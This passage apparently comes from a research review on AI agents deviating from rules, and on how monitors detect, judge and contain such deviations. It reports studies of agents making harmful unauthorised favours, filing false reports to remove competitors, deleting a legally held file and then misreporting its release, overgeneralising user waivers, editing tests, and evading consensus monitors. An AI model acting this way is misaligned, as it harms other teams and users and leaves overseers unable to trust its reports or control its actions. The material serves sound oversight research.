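Under the first rule, agents could ask only the reviewer for changes to files they didn't own. Agents who needed changes always followed it. But the files' owners could still read the review requests in the shared channel, and on 61 per cent of tasks they made the change anyway. These favours were about as likely to do harm as they were before the rule.

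Removing the shared channel eliminated volunteered favours, because owners no longer saw requests to the reviewer. Requesters could still message owners privately, and about half of the direct requests led to a favour. This measure also depends on agents having no other way to communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation coordinated without authorisation and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

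The own-task rule barred agents from making, approving or agreeing to any change that their own task didn't need, even if another agent asked. It eliminated favours and therefore the harm from them. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that limiting what helpers may change works better than limiting whom requesters may ask, and note that owners still completed all their tasks. Their discussion leaves out the requesters, whose success rate fell from 86 per cent to zero.

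This was bound to happen, because the requester can't complete FavorBench's tasks without a change to the owner's file, and with the reviewer absent, a favour was the only way to get one. The rule also blocked all the safe favours. Without the rule, every favour on the harmless tasks and more than half of those on traps had been safe. How much the rule hinders work in practice depends on how often the reviewer is away and how long the requester can wait.

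The success of the own-task rule also raises doubt about whether the owners had been breaking a rule before. The standard instructions said that the reviewer makes changes to files that belong to someone else, but they did not tell owners to refuse to change their own files for another agent, so an owner could reasonably think this was allowed. Once the instructions prohibited it, owners did no favours in 200 tasks. The agents seem to have missed the purpose of the review procedure rather than ignored an explicit prohibition.

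### Penalties and reports of damage

A designer may want to keep the safe favours. Choudhury and colleagues tried two ways to do this in runs that contained only trap tasks.

The first was a penalty. After each task, the experimenters ran the absent teams' hidden tests, and both agents lost 10 points for every test that failed. The second was to report the damage before the next task, without a penalty. A raw report listed the failed tests, the shared files that had changed, and the files that would fix the failures if restored. A causal report also identified the exact item responsible, such as the list of channels. The table converts the experimenters' percentages into counts out of 200 tasks.

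| Condition | Safe favours | Harmful favours | Requesters that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 87 | 68 | 155 |
| Penalty | 107 | 34 | 141 |
| Raw report | 123 | 42 | 166 |
| Causal report | 138 | 36 | 167 |

Harmful favours fell from 43.9 per cent of all favours to 24.1 per cent with the penalty, 25.5 per cent with the raw report and 20.7 per cent with the causal report. The number of harmful favours was about the same with the penalty and the causal report, but 26 more requesters succeeded with the causal report. The penalty worked partly by discouraging help. In one case, an owner who faced no penalty made the safe change of keeping one service's logs for a year and leaving the default for all other services alone. Under the penalty, the owner endorsed the same change but did not make it, and the requester kept asking the absent reviewer to approve it.

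In other cases the penalty led to a better favour. One requester needed to fetch more records at a time. Without a penalty, the owner raised the shared limit on page size from 100 to 1,000, which affected every service that used it. With the penalty, the requester proposed a separate limit for its own service, and the owner added it.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of losing points from the effect of information, because agents under the penalty also received a running count of failed tests. Reports of damage also arrive too late to prevent the first failure. Even with the causal report, agents did 36 harmful favours in 200 tasks, although each had a safe alternative.

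### Allowing only favours certified as safe

The penalty and the reports both rely on tests of the absent teams' services. A designer who has such tests could run them before accepting an edit. Choudhury and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, which they call the "guarded scope law". An agent may freely change anything that its own task requires. It may make another change on a peer's behalf only if a safety check certifies the edit. In symbols, agent *j* may make an edit *A* that changes the set *W* only if

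*W* ⊆ *T*(*j*) or *C*(*s*, *A*) = SAFE

where *s* is the present state of the code and *C* is the check. They call the check *sound* if every edit that it certifies, applied alone, leaves everyone except the requester at least as well off as before. This includes the helper and the absent teams.

They prove that under this rule no permitted edit harms anyone except possibly the agent it was meant to benefit. The proof goes through the three ways in which an edit can take place:

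1. The reviewer approves it. The proof assumes that the reviewer never approves a harmful change.
2. An owner makes it for its own task. The proof assumes that such edits never harm anyone.
3. An owner makes it for another agent after the check has certified it. It is then harmless because the check is sound.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Real reviewers miss things, and an agent can break someone else's service while doing its own job. The third step only restates the definition of a sound check, so the practical difficulty is building one. Ordinary tests aren't enough. In FavorBench, the tests that agents could run still passed after harmful edits. The absent teams' own tests would catch more, but they detect only the failures that someone thought to test for.

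A check that never certifies anything is sound but useless, because it turns the rule into the own-task rule, under which every requester failed. The rule is useful only if the check certifies many of the safe favours. In the runs without a penalty or report, a perfect check would have allowed the 87 safe favours and blocked the 68 harmful ones. If every blocked agent had then found the safe alternative, up to 155 requesters would have succeeded without harm to anyone. This is only an estimate, because Choudhury and colleagues did not test the rule and agents might behave differently under it.

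The guarantee covers each edit alone, so the order of checking matters when several agents edit at once. Suppose a shared pool has 10 free units of computing capacity, and an absent team's service will need 4 of them. Giving 4 units to either of two agents is safe on its own. But if the system checks both edits against the original pool and then applies both, only 2 units are left and the service fails. Checking the second edit after applying the first would prevent this.

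A certified favour would be a sanctioned deviation. Its conditions are looser in one respect than Yehia and colleagues' legitimacy test, which also requires that no lawful alternative exists. Under the guarded law, an owner could make a certified change even when the reviewer was available. This is harmless if the reviewer's only job is to protect other teams, as in FavorBench. In a real project, the reviewer may also look for poor design or security flaws, which a check for damage to existing services could miss.

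## Telling helpful deviation from harmful failure

The guarded scope law depends on a check that can tell a safe edit from a harmful one. A group's monitor, which may be a person, a program or another agent, usually has only weaker evidence, such as a robot in the wrong place or a value that doesn't match a prediction. The monitor may need to know whether any agent deviated, which one, why, and whether the group gained or lost. Control theory gives exact answers about whether an agent deviated and which one, but the reason and the effect on the group are much harder to establish.

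### Finding the agent that deviated

Pasqualetti and colleagues treat misbehaviour as an unknown input *u* to a consensus network. Each agent knows the network and its weights but sees only its neighbours' values. Write *y*ⱼ(*x*, *u*, *t*) for what agent *j* sees at time *t* if the group starts from the values *x* and some agents add the input *u*. Agent *j* can't detect the input if

*y*ⱼ(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*ⱼ(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every time *t*

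where *x*₁ holds the real starting values and *x*₂ some other possible ones. In words, a fully compliant group with different readings would have looked the same. If no compliant group fits the observations, somebody deviated, and agent *j* can look for the culprits whose misbehaviour would fit. It has identified them if only one set does.

Suppose four agents form a ring, and each repeatedly moves to the mean of its own value and its two neighbours' values. All four start at 6. Agent 1 sees agents 2 and 4 but not agent 3. At most one agent misbehaves, and every agent sends the same value to both neighbours.

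In the first round agent 2 wrongly adds 1 and moves to 7, while agent 4 stays at 6. Moving to 7 would be correct if agent 3 had started at 9, and staying at 6 would be correct if agent 3 had started at 6. Agent 1 now knows that one of its neighbours deviated, but not which one.

If agent 2 has a fault that adds 1 every time, agent 1 can detect it in the next round. If agent 3 had really started at 9, an honest agent 2 would now move to 6.67. Agent 2 moves to 7.33 instead, so agent 4 can't be the only misbehaving agent, and agent 1 has identified agent 2 as faulty.

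A malicious agent 2 can avoid this by adding 1/3 in the second round, 1/9 in the third, and so on. It then moves exactly as an honest agent would if agent 3 had started at 9, so agent 1 never finds out which neighbour is lying. The group ends up at 6.375 instead of 6. Agent 4 can tell from its own observations that agent 2 is malicious, but agent 1 couldn't rely on its report, because a malicious agent 4 would make the same accusation.

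The number of misbehaving agents that can be identified depends on the network's *connectivity*, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. The ring has a connectivity of 2, since removing agents 2 and 4 separates agent 1 from agent 3. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, for almost all choices of weights, every honest agent can identify *k* malicious agents if the connectivity is at least 2*k* + 1, and *k* faulty agents if it is at least *k* + 1. Honest agents in the ring can therefore identify one faulty agent but no malicious ones. In a network with a connectivity of 5, they can identify four faulty agents or two malicious ones.

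The bounds differ because malicious agents can coordinate false reports. If an observer learns about a hidden part of the network through 2*k* neighbours, *k* malicious neighbours can send reports as consistent as those from the *k* honest ones, and the observer needs one more honest neighbour to tell which are true. Faulty agents don't know the state of the network, so their false reports could be consistent only by accident, as if the fault in agent 2 happened to shrink to exactly a third each round. A single honest route is therefore enough to expose them. With no honest route, the observer can't tell a fault in the hidden part from faults in the agents that relay its values.

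Pasqualetti and colleagues call a set of agents malicious if its input could equally have come from a different set, and faulty otherwise. Because this definition ignores motive, an agent that secretly corrects a mistake can count as malicious, and a clumsy saboteur can count as faulty.

The complete method also requires every agent to know the whole network and test every set of *k* + 1 other agents, where *k* is the maximum number of misbehaving agents. With 31 agents and *k* = 3, each agent must test 27,405 sets. A less demanding version requires each agent to know only its own part of the network, but it identifies only deviations above a threshold.

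### Monitoring the neighbours

*Distributed Fault Detection for Interconnected Second-Order Systems with Applications to Power Networks*, by Shames, Teixeira and colleagues, details the kind of neighbour monitoring that their 2012 article outlines. It considers agents that each have a position and a velocity or, in an electricity grid, a phase and a frequency.

An observer is a simulation of the kind used in leader selection, and each agent runs one for each neighbour. Each observer is insensitive to faults in its assigned neighbour but sensitive to faults in all the others. Suppose an agent monitors A, B and C, and A develops a fault. The observers assigned to B and C produce large residuals, while the one assigned to A still predicts correctly, so its small residual identifies A as the faulty neighbour.

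If A and B fail together, all three residuals grow, because each observer is sensitive to at least one of the two faults. The agent can then detect that something is wrong but can't identify which agents are faulty. Shames and colleagues suggest adding observers that are insensitive to several faults at once. To trace a fault in a neighbour's velocity, the agent must also measure the velocities of all its neighbours, not just their positions.

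A residual can also appear when nobody has deviated, as when a robot swerves round an obstacle the monitor can't see. *Decentralized Intrusion Detection* discusses the problem of distinguishing a faulty or malicious neighbour from one that is responding correctly to agents outside the monitor's range. The monitor's model may also be wrong. *Distributed Fault Detection and Isolation Resilient to Network Model Uncertainties* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem.

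### Why a residual can't measure benefit

Both methods compare an agent's behaviour with the protocol, and neither uses the system objective *J*. In the row of three agents, the readings are 0, 6 and 3, and the true average is 3. Under the protocol, the third agent should move to 4.5 in the first round. If it stays at 3, as in the earlier example, it departs from the protocol by 1.5 in that round, and *B* is about +0.43. If it moves to 6 and stays there, it departs by the same amount in that round, but the group ends up at 6 and *B* is about −2.57.

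Some deviations affect the group without producing any residual. Suppose the middle agent, whose reading is 6, starts from 5 instead and then follows the protocol exactly. No monitor can detect this, because 5 is a possible reading. The group settles on exactly 3, whereas it would have settled on 3.43 if the agent had been honest. If the agent had started from 10, the deviation would also have gone undetected, and the group would have settled on 5.14. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that a monitor can reject starting values outside a plausible range, but that wouldn't help here if readings of 10 were common.

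In Shames and colleagues' power network, a fault is any unexpected change in how much electricity a node generates or uses. Unexpected extra generation during a shortage would therefore set off the same alarm as a sudden loss of generation.

Some engineers assume that all misbehavior is harmful. *Self-Policing Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* distinguishes nodes that misbehave to save power, to attack the network or by accident, but treats the effect as harmful in every case. That is reasonable where nodes depend on one another to pass on messages, but a monitor built on this assumption will never identify a deviation as beneficial.

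### Reports from other agents

The agents affected by a deviation may know more about its effects than a monitor does. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether language-model agents report one another honestly. They simulated marketing agents that compete for votes on social media, chatbots that compete for users, and fishing businesses that share a lake. Each simulation had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and any agent could report another for breaking them. At first, a single report removed the accused agent.

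Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Some bad agents were unintentional. Ye and Steinhardt had trained them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Such training tends to make models misbehave more widely. Other bad agents were intentional and had instructions to win at all costs or, in harsher versions, to abuse the reporting system.

In the marketing and chatbot simulations, reports from unintentional bad agents were false much more often than reports from good agents, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives, since a marketing agent gains when any competitor disappears, whereas a fishing business gains when the agents that overfish disappear. Even in the fishing simulation, intentional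 bad agents filed many false reports, and most of the fishing businesses were gone within three rounds. A report is therefore better evidence when the reporter would suffer from the violation and has nothing to gain from a false accusation.

Only the unintentional bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors. Such statements are direct evidence of motive, but an agent can have the same plan without writing it down, so a monitor can't conclude from their absence that the agent acted in good faith.

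Ye and Steinhardt then tried several ways to make reports more reliable. In "Checked", a small language model examines each report before the system removes anyone. "Backfire" adds a penalty, removing the reporter if the check rejects the report. "EscRepVote" instead gives each reporter a reputation

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

where *v* counts its valid reports, *f* its false ones, and *k* sets the size of the penalty. Everyone starts at 2/3. The system checks an accused agent only when the reputations of those who reported it add up to at least 2/3. With *k* = 3, an agent with one valid and one false report has a reputation of 0.43, and an agent with five of each has 0.13. An agent therefore can't make up for regular false reports by mixing in an equal number of true ones.

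Each score in the table compares how readily a method removed agents that broke a norm with how readily it removed agents that never did. A score of 1 is no better than chance. The intentional agents here had instructions to win at all costs but no hint about abusing reports.

| Simulation and type of bad agent | Every report removes | Checked | Backfire | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, unintentional | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
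| Marketing, intentional | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.25 |
| Chatbots, unintentional | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, intentional | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.93 |
| Fishing, unintentional | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, intentional | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.91 |

Backfire did worse than chance in one setting because it removes honest reporters when they file mistaken reports or when the checking model makes errors. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report, but gives that agent's later reports less weight. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best method removed half as many good agents as the original system while removing the same share of bad ones.

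All these scores depend on another language model's judgement of which agents broke a norm. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge for 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and its errors were mostly missed violations. It assessed only whether an agent broke a norm, not whether anyone was worse off. An agent that broke a norm and helped everybody would therefore have counted as bad, and an accurate report would have led to its removal.

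### When the agent doesn't know that it is breaking a rule

An accused agent may have had no way to know it was breaking a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe an office assistant whose user asks it to share a folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names, but one of them, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a staffing plan that only managers and human resources may see. Nothing the assistant can read reveals this. Wu and Gong call such a case a *policy-invisible violation* because the facts that make the action a violation are hidden from the agent.

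Five models each received 60 risky requests and 60 safe ones. Each model committed a violation in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. The agents' instructions told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which may have raised the figure. Adding the company's general rules to the instructions, without facts about particular files or people, cut the overall rate from 95 to 41 per cent. With these rules, the rate ranged from 25 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. All five models now have newer successors, which may be more cautious, but they can't apply a restriction reliably without information about which file it covers.

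A monitor that looks for bad intentions will find nothing in these cases, because a cooperative agent did what a cooperative user asked. Checking each action separately may not help either. In another case, the agent reads a document meant for a business partner, then a confidential financial report, then emails the partner a summary of both. The agent is allowed to read each document, and the violation occurs only when it sends the summary.

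Wu and Gong's remedy, Sentinel, applies each proposed action to a temporary copy of the company's records of people, documents and projects. It tests the result against seven rules, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. Its decisions matched human reviewers' labels in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 69 per cent for a filter that checked only visible content. But Sentinel had complete records, which few companies could supply, and its rules covered the same eight kinds of violation that the test included.

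Sentinel checks whether an act is permitted, not whether it helps. An unpermitted act can also help because of facts unknown to anyone in the system. For example, a warehouse robot that mistakenly takes a tool to the wrong rack has helped if the correct storage area has flooded, even if neither the robot nor the monitor has detected the flood.

### How accurate a judge has to be

Suppose a monitor allows a deviation only if a judge classifies it as helpful. Of 1,000 deviations, 100 help and 900 harm, and the judge is right 90 per cent of the time about each kind. The monitor then allows 90 helpful deviations and 90 harmful ones, so an allowed deviation is as likely to harm as to help. The judge is right about 900 deviations overall, but rejecting all 1,000 would be just as accurate.

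The result depends on how common helpful deviations are in the first place.

| Helpful deviations in every 1,000 | Helpful ones admitted | Harmful ones admitted | Chance that an admitted one helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Whether even odds are good enough depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that a deviation helps, given everything the monitor knows, including the judge's verdict. Let *G* be the average gain if it helps and *L* the average loss if it harms, both measured against full compliance. Rejecting the deviation gives a *B* of zero. Admitting it gives, on average,

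*B* = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

so the monitor should admit it only if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If a harmful deviation loses as much as a helpful one gains, *p* must be above one half, and the judge in the example only breaks even. If it loses five times as much, *p* must be above 5/6, and admitting the 180 deviations would gain 90 and lose 450. A judge equally accurate about both kinds of deviation would then have to be right more than 97.8 per cent of the time to be worth using.

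The value of *p* in the condition should be the true chance of benefit, which is only 0.5 here, but it is easy to use the judge's accuracy of 0.9 by mistake. A monitor that did so would accept losses up to nine times the gain.

A second judge can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. If both must approve a deviation, they admit 81 helpful ones and nine harmful ones, which raises *p* to 0.9. Two copies of the same language model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little.

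The same arithmetic applies to published accuracy figures. In Wu and Gong's test, where about half of the runs were violations, Sentinel blocked five of the 295 compliant runs and failed to block 37 of the 304 violations. If nine in ten proposed actions were harmful and Sentinel's error rates stayed the same, it would let through about 98 good actions and 110 harmful ones in every 1,000.

The loss *L* also has to include rare disasters. If 89 of the 90 harmful deviations each cause a loss of 1 and the last causes a loss of 1,000, the average loss is about 12. A monitor with a short record may have no instance of the large loss, and would then set *L* at 1.

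### Harm that comes late or can't be undone

Judging a deviation by its results takes time. In the earlier example with readings of 0, 11 and 7, an agent stuck at 7 improved the group's accuracy for six rounds and reduced it from the seventh onward, so a monitor that measured *B* after three rounds would have classified the deviation as helpful.

Delayed harm also distorts the record a monitor uses to estimate *p*. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 past deviations were harmful, but a third of those looked helpful when the monitor reviewed them. The record would then contain 400 deviations marked helpful instead of 100. With a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time, the monitor would estimate *p* at about 0.86, when the true value is 0.5. If *L* is three times *G*, the condition requires *p* to be above 0.75, so the monitor would admit deviations that, on average, lose more than they gain.

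When a monitor can reverse damage, it can reasonably allow deviations that might turn out to be harmful. Suppose a harmful deviation causes a loss of 20 if it isn't reversed, but the monitor detects nine in ten in time to reverse them, with a loss of 1 each. The expected loss from a harmful deviation is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. If a deviation is equally likely to help or harm, a potential gain of 5 justifies allowing it, but would not if the damage were permanent. In the programming benchmark, reports of damage reduced harmful favours, and the experimenters also reset the code after every task. Neither measure would help if an agent had deleted the only copy of a file.

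Permanent damage can also make the average a poor guide. If each admitted deviation has a 1 per cent chance of shutting the system down for good, the system has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 of them. Gains from earlier deviations don't restore a system that has shut down, so a designer may want a firm limit on the risk as well as a positive expected *B*. Sentinel has a rule of this kind, which requires the user to confirm before an agent deletes an email thread that the records mark as important, such as one about a current legal case.

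### Declaring a deviation in advance

Agents could make the monitor's work easier by declaring a deviation before they act. A useful declaration would state the rule the agent would break, the intended action, the expected benefit, who else might be affected, and how to reverse the action. If the monitor agrees, the deviation is authorized.

If an agent declares a planned deviation in advance, the monitor can tell it apart from a fault. The observers that Shames and colleagues use already allow for known inputs, such as the planned output of a power station. Suppose agent 2 in the ring of four announces that it will add 1 in the first round. Agent 1 can subtract 1 before it compares its neighbours, and their values then agree. If agent 2 adds 1.5 instead, a mismatch of 0.5 remains, so agent 1 knows that something besides the declared deviation has happened. In leader selection, however, Shames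 and colleagues intend the unannounced deviation itself to be the message.

Before any damage occurs, the monitor can also check a declared action against facts the agent lacks. It can compare the benefit the agent predicted with the actual result, and use the list of those affected to see whom to ask.

Declarations may also improve the odds if harmful agents make them less often. Suppose all 100 helpful deviations in the example are declared, but only half of the 900 harmful ones are, and the monitor considers only declared deviations. The judge then admits 90 helpful and 45 harmful ones, and *p* rises from one half to two thirds. This advantage disappears if dishonest agents learn to declare their deviations as often as honest agents do. The monitor can then rely only on the content of the declarations, which a dishonest agent can invent.

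An agent also can't declare a deviation that it doesn't know about. Wu and Gong's office assistants had no reason to announce anything because, as far as they could tell, they weren't breaking a rule. A robot with a faulty map has the same problem, so the monitor has to check undeclared actions as well as declared ones. In an emergency, there may be no time for approval, but an agent could still declare its deviation as it acts.

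Requiring agents to declare deviations has a drawback even when every agent is honest. If the monitor reverses every undeclared deviation, it also reverses helpful accidents. For example, if an agent put the drill on a rack closer to that day's work because its map was faulty, the monitor would return the drill to its usual place, further away.

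## How one tolerated deviation leads to others

When a monitor allows a deviation that happens to help, the system keeps the benefit, but the decision also sets a precedent. If nothing goes wrong, the agents and their human supervisors may come to see that kind of deviation as normal and allow it where it does harm.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. The shuttle had landed safely, so NASA and the boosters' manufacturer treated the damage as an acceptable risk. They found more damage after later flights, which also landed safely, and gradually accepted more of it. In January 1986, Challenger took off on an unusually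 cold morning, a joint failed, and all seven crew members died. In Vaughan's account, the managers followed the rules. They approved each step through the official reviews, where they treated the earlier flights as evidence that the next one would be safe.

The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last were weak evidence of safety. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the first 24 would all have landed safely about 38 per cent of the time. For the same reason, a supervisor who sees an agent skip a safety check ten times without harm has learned little about whether skipping it is safe.

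### A correct decision that leads to a wrong one

Language-model agents can generalise from a single decision. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* tests small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out a larger cloud model's requests to delete old files, pay refunds or remove software packages. For each item, the agent can act on it, skip it or ask the user. Some items are off limits, such as files that nobody may delete because they are under a legal hold.

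Each test compares two queues of ten items that differ only in the third. In one queue, the third item is an ordinary file. In the other, it is a file with a legal hold that the legal department has lifted, so deleting it is correct. The seventh item in both queues is a file whose hold is still active. The effect of the precedent is

Δ = P(violation after the lifted hold) − P(violation after the ordinary file)

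An agent that judged each file by that file's own status would have a Δ of zero. The table shows how often each model acted on the forbidden item.

| Model | After an ordinary item | After a permitted look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 25.5% | 47.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
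| MiniCPM5-2B | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 5.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Jais-3-7B | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0% | 0.3% |

The rate rose in all 13 models, although the rises for Gemma (*p* = 0.058) and Seed-OSS (*p* = 0.12) could be due to chance. The table gives each model's results at the sampling setting that produced the largest effect, so the usual effect may be smaller. But a cloud model can ask again after a refusal. The most affected agent carried out the request at least once in about three-quarters of cases when the experimenters sent it in ten fresh sessions.

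To find the cause, the experimenters edited the agents' histories. When they changed the record to show that the agent had skipped the permitted look-alike, the agent became more likely to skip the forbidden item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. The agents were therefore copying their earlier decision on a similar item instead of checking the new item's status. When asked for a verdict just before acting, most models wrote that the forbidden item was allowed. One agent deleted a file still on hold and then reported that the legal department had released it.

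At the shuttle programme, acceptance grew over years. Here, one precedent was enough, and three more added little.

The remedy, Paired Decision Distillation, retrains an affected model to copy the decisions of Qwen3.8-27B, which the precedent hardly affects. Every training queue contains both a forbidden item and a permitted look-alike. In new tests, the eleven retrained models acted on the forbidden item about 0.1 per cent of the time or less. They still acted on the permitted look-alikes at least as often as before, so they had not just become more cautious. Retraining without the permitted look-alikes raised granite-4.2-8B's violation rate from 18 to 58 per cent. The remedy also worked on two new kinds of task in most models, but two models fell short of the experimenters' standard.

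### From permitted exceptions to broken rules

In these experiments, the precedent is a correct action that no rule forbids. The result may not extend to helpful deviations, where an agent breaks a rule and the group gains. An agent might copy a helpful violation just as readily, or it might recognise it as exceptional and copy it less.

Evidence suggests that models copy harmful precedents, but only under some conditions. *History Anchors* (2026) gave 17 models a record of earlier unsafe actions and let them choose what to do next. Every flagship model that otherwise made no unsafe choices made them at least 90 per cent of the time when it was also told to stay consistent with that record. The instruction alone didn't have this effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview switched to unsafe choices after one unsafe action in the record and GPT-5.5 after three, while smaller reasoning models were largely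 unaffected.

A user who waives a rule for one task is a closer parallel to a tolerated deviation. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied what agents remember of such waivers. An agent doing a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, asked the user to confirm. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. Across five models, 69 to 94 per cent of these notes stated a standing rule. Of 599 notes that were rated, 93 per cent were broader than what the user had said.

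The agents then started new sessions with high-stakes tasks, such as changing where payments go. In each task, asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped this step less than 1 per cent of the time. With a note, Sonnet skipped it 66 to 81 per cent of the time and Opus 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores, but they had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

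Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the exception can spread. Suppose the user waives confirmation in one situation. If the agent's note leaves out that limit, an agent that follows the note exactly will act without asking in every situation. An agent can also apply an accurate note too broadly. When the two models received the original conversation instead of their own notes, they still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 per cent of cases.

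These results make it plausible that one helpful violation would lead to others, since agents applied both permissions and rule waivers too broadly. None of the experiments tested a forbidden action that turned out well, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Repetition and the example of others

*The Helpful Agent Problem* cites *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and Yang, as showing that agents can come to violate protocols through repeated interaction, even when nobody instructs them to misbehave. Shi, Zhang and Yang also found that the policy's wording and whether agents can see what their peers do can substantially change these failures.

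Favours also became more common over time. In runs made up only of trap tasks, agents did a favour 50 per cent of the time on the first task without a reviewer, and about 85 per cent of the time on later ones. The rise looks like normalization, but the agents were also learning that the reviewer no longer answered. A comparison on the CooperBench tasks casts some doubt on normalization as the explanation. Keeping the full history of earlier tasks raised Gemini's favour rate from 71 to 87.5 per cent, but lowered GPT's from 61 to 56 per cent and barely changed DeepSeek's.

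Agents don't simply copy each other. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven programming tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. Each task had a real bug to fix and a test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions prohibited changing the tests. In some runs, the agent received a message saying that another agent had changed the test without penalty. No agent followed this example in 53 runs across all versions of the experiment.

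However, the instructions in 37 of those runs told agents not to treat a peer's behaviour or an unpunished precedent as permission. Only 16 runs tested the precedent without that warning. If agents had a one in ten chance of following the example, all 16 runs would be free of violations about 19 per cent of the time. A message falsely stating that a person had authorised the change had more effect. Agents then edited the test in three of 52 runs, although Gemini undid its edit on the next turn.

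Zhang also let teams of three agents share a message board. When one agent posted that a test was contradictory, the others usually inspected the code before agreeing or acting. This helps protect against false reports, but it doesn't show whether agents would adopt a peer's bad habit. An agent can confirm that a test is contradictory by reading it, but it can't read the code to find out whether the group should tolerate an exception. No agent in these teams received a message urging it to break the rule. In the favour experiments, by contrast, owners often acted on requests they had only seen in a shared channel, and the facts in those requests could be accurate.

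### When a minority changes the convention

An agent that keeps using an exception may influence others simply because they have to work with it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* with groups of language-model agents, usually 24. In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter without communicating. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last few rounds and did not know they belonged to a larger group. Even so, the whole group soon settled on one letter.

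The experimenters then added agents that always chose a different letter. If there were enough of them, all the other agents switched to that letter. The share required ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. In one model, the group abandoned the weaker of two letters without any such agents.

In a simplified version, each agent copies whichever letter most of its last five partners used. If a quarter of a large group always uses the new letter, each of the other agents has about a 10 per cent chance of having seen it from at least three of its last five partners. Agents that have done so switch, which makes the new letter more common, so more agents switch. In this version, a committed group of about one in six is enough to convert everyone. With one in ten, the new letter spreads slightly and then stalls.

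The agents gain points only for matching, so nothing in this process favours the better convention. A minority could replace a harmful convention or a useful one. This is an inference, because Ashery and colleagues used letters that were equally good. The result applies best to coordination rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. A few violators will have less influence if an agent does better by following the rule whatever its partners do.

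Reversing a change can be much harder than making it. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes groups that chose between labels for emotions. One group of DeepSeek agents switched labels when just 3 per cent of agents promoted the new one, but restoring the old label took more than 63 per cent. For another pair of labels, no number of committed agents could restore the old one. A designer who lets an exception become the convention therefore can't count on a few compliant agents to restore the rule.

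### Keeping an exception from spreading

A designer who allows a deviation can limit where it applies and how long it lasts, record the reason, and make sure agents return to the rule. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, mostly on exceptions that were already permitted.

The own-task rule, the most direct limit on scope, stopped safe favours along with harmful ones, and the looser guarded scope law remains untested. Stating the scope in an agent's memory probably helps, since Liang and colleagues found that agents usually acted unsafely more often with their own notes than with the original conversation. But it isn't enough by itself, because agents given the conversation still exceeded the original scope it preserved. The breadth of a note also didn't reliably predict how unsafely an agent would act, so a supervisor can't judge the risk from the notes alone.

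Limits on duration have received much less attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found methods for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them, letting them expire, or auditing whether they were still valid when used. An agent can therefore keep using an exception long after the reason for it has gone.

A related measure stops an exception from influencing even the next decision. In the precedent experiment, a "clean-context gate" had the same model re-evaluate each action without the earlier history, and allowed the action only if the model still judged it permitted. This removed the effect in six of the seven models tested, but it required an extra model call for every action, and the agents asked the user more often.

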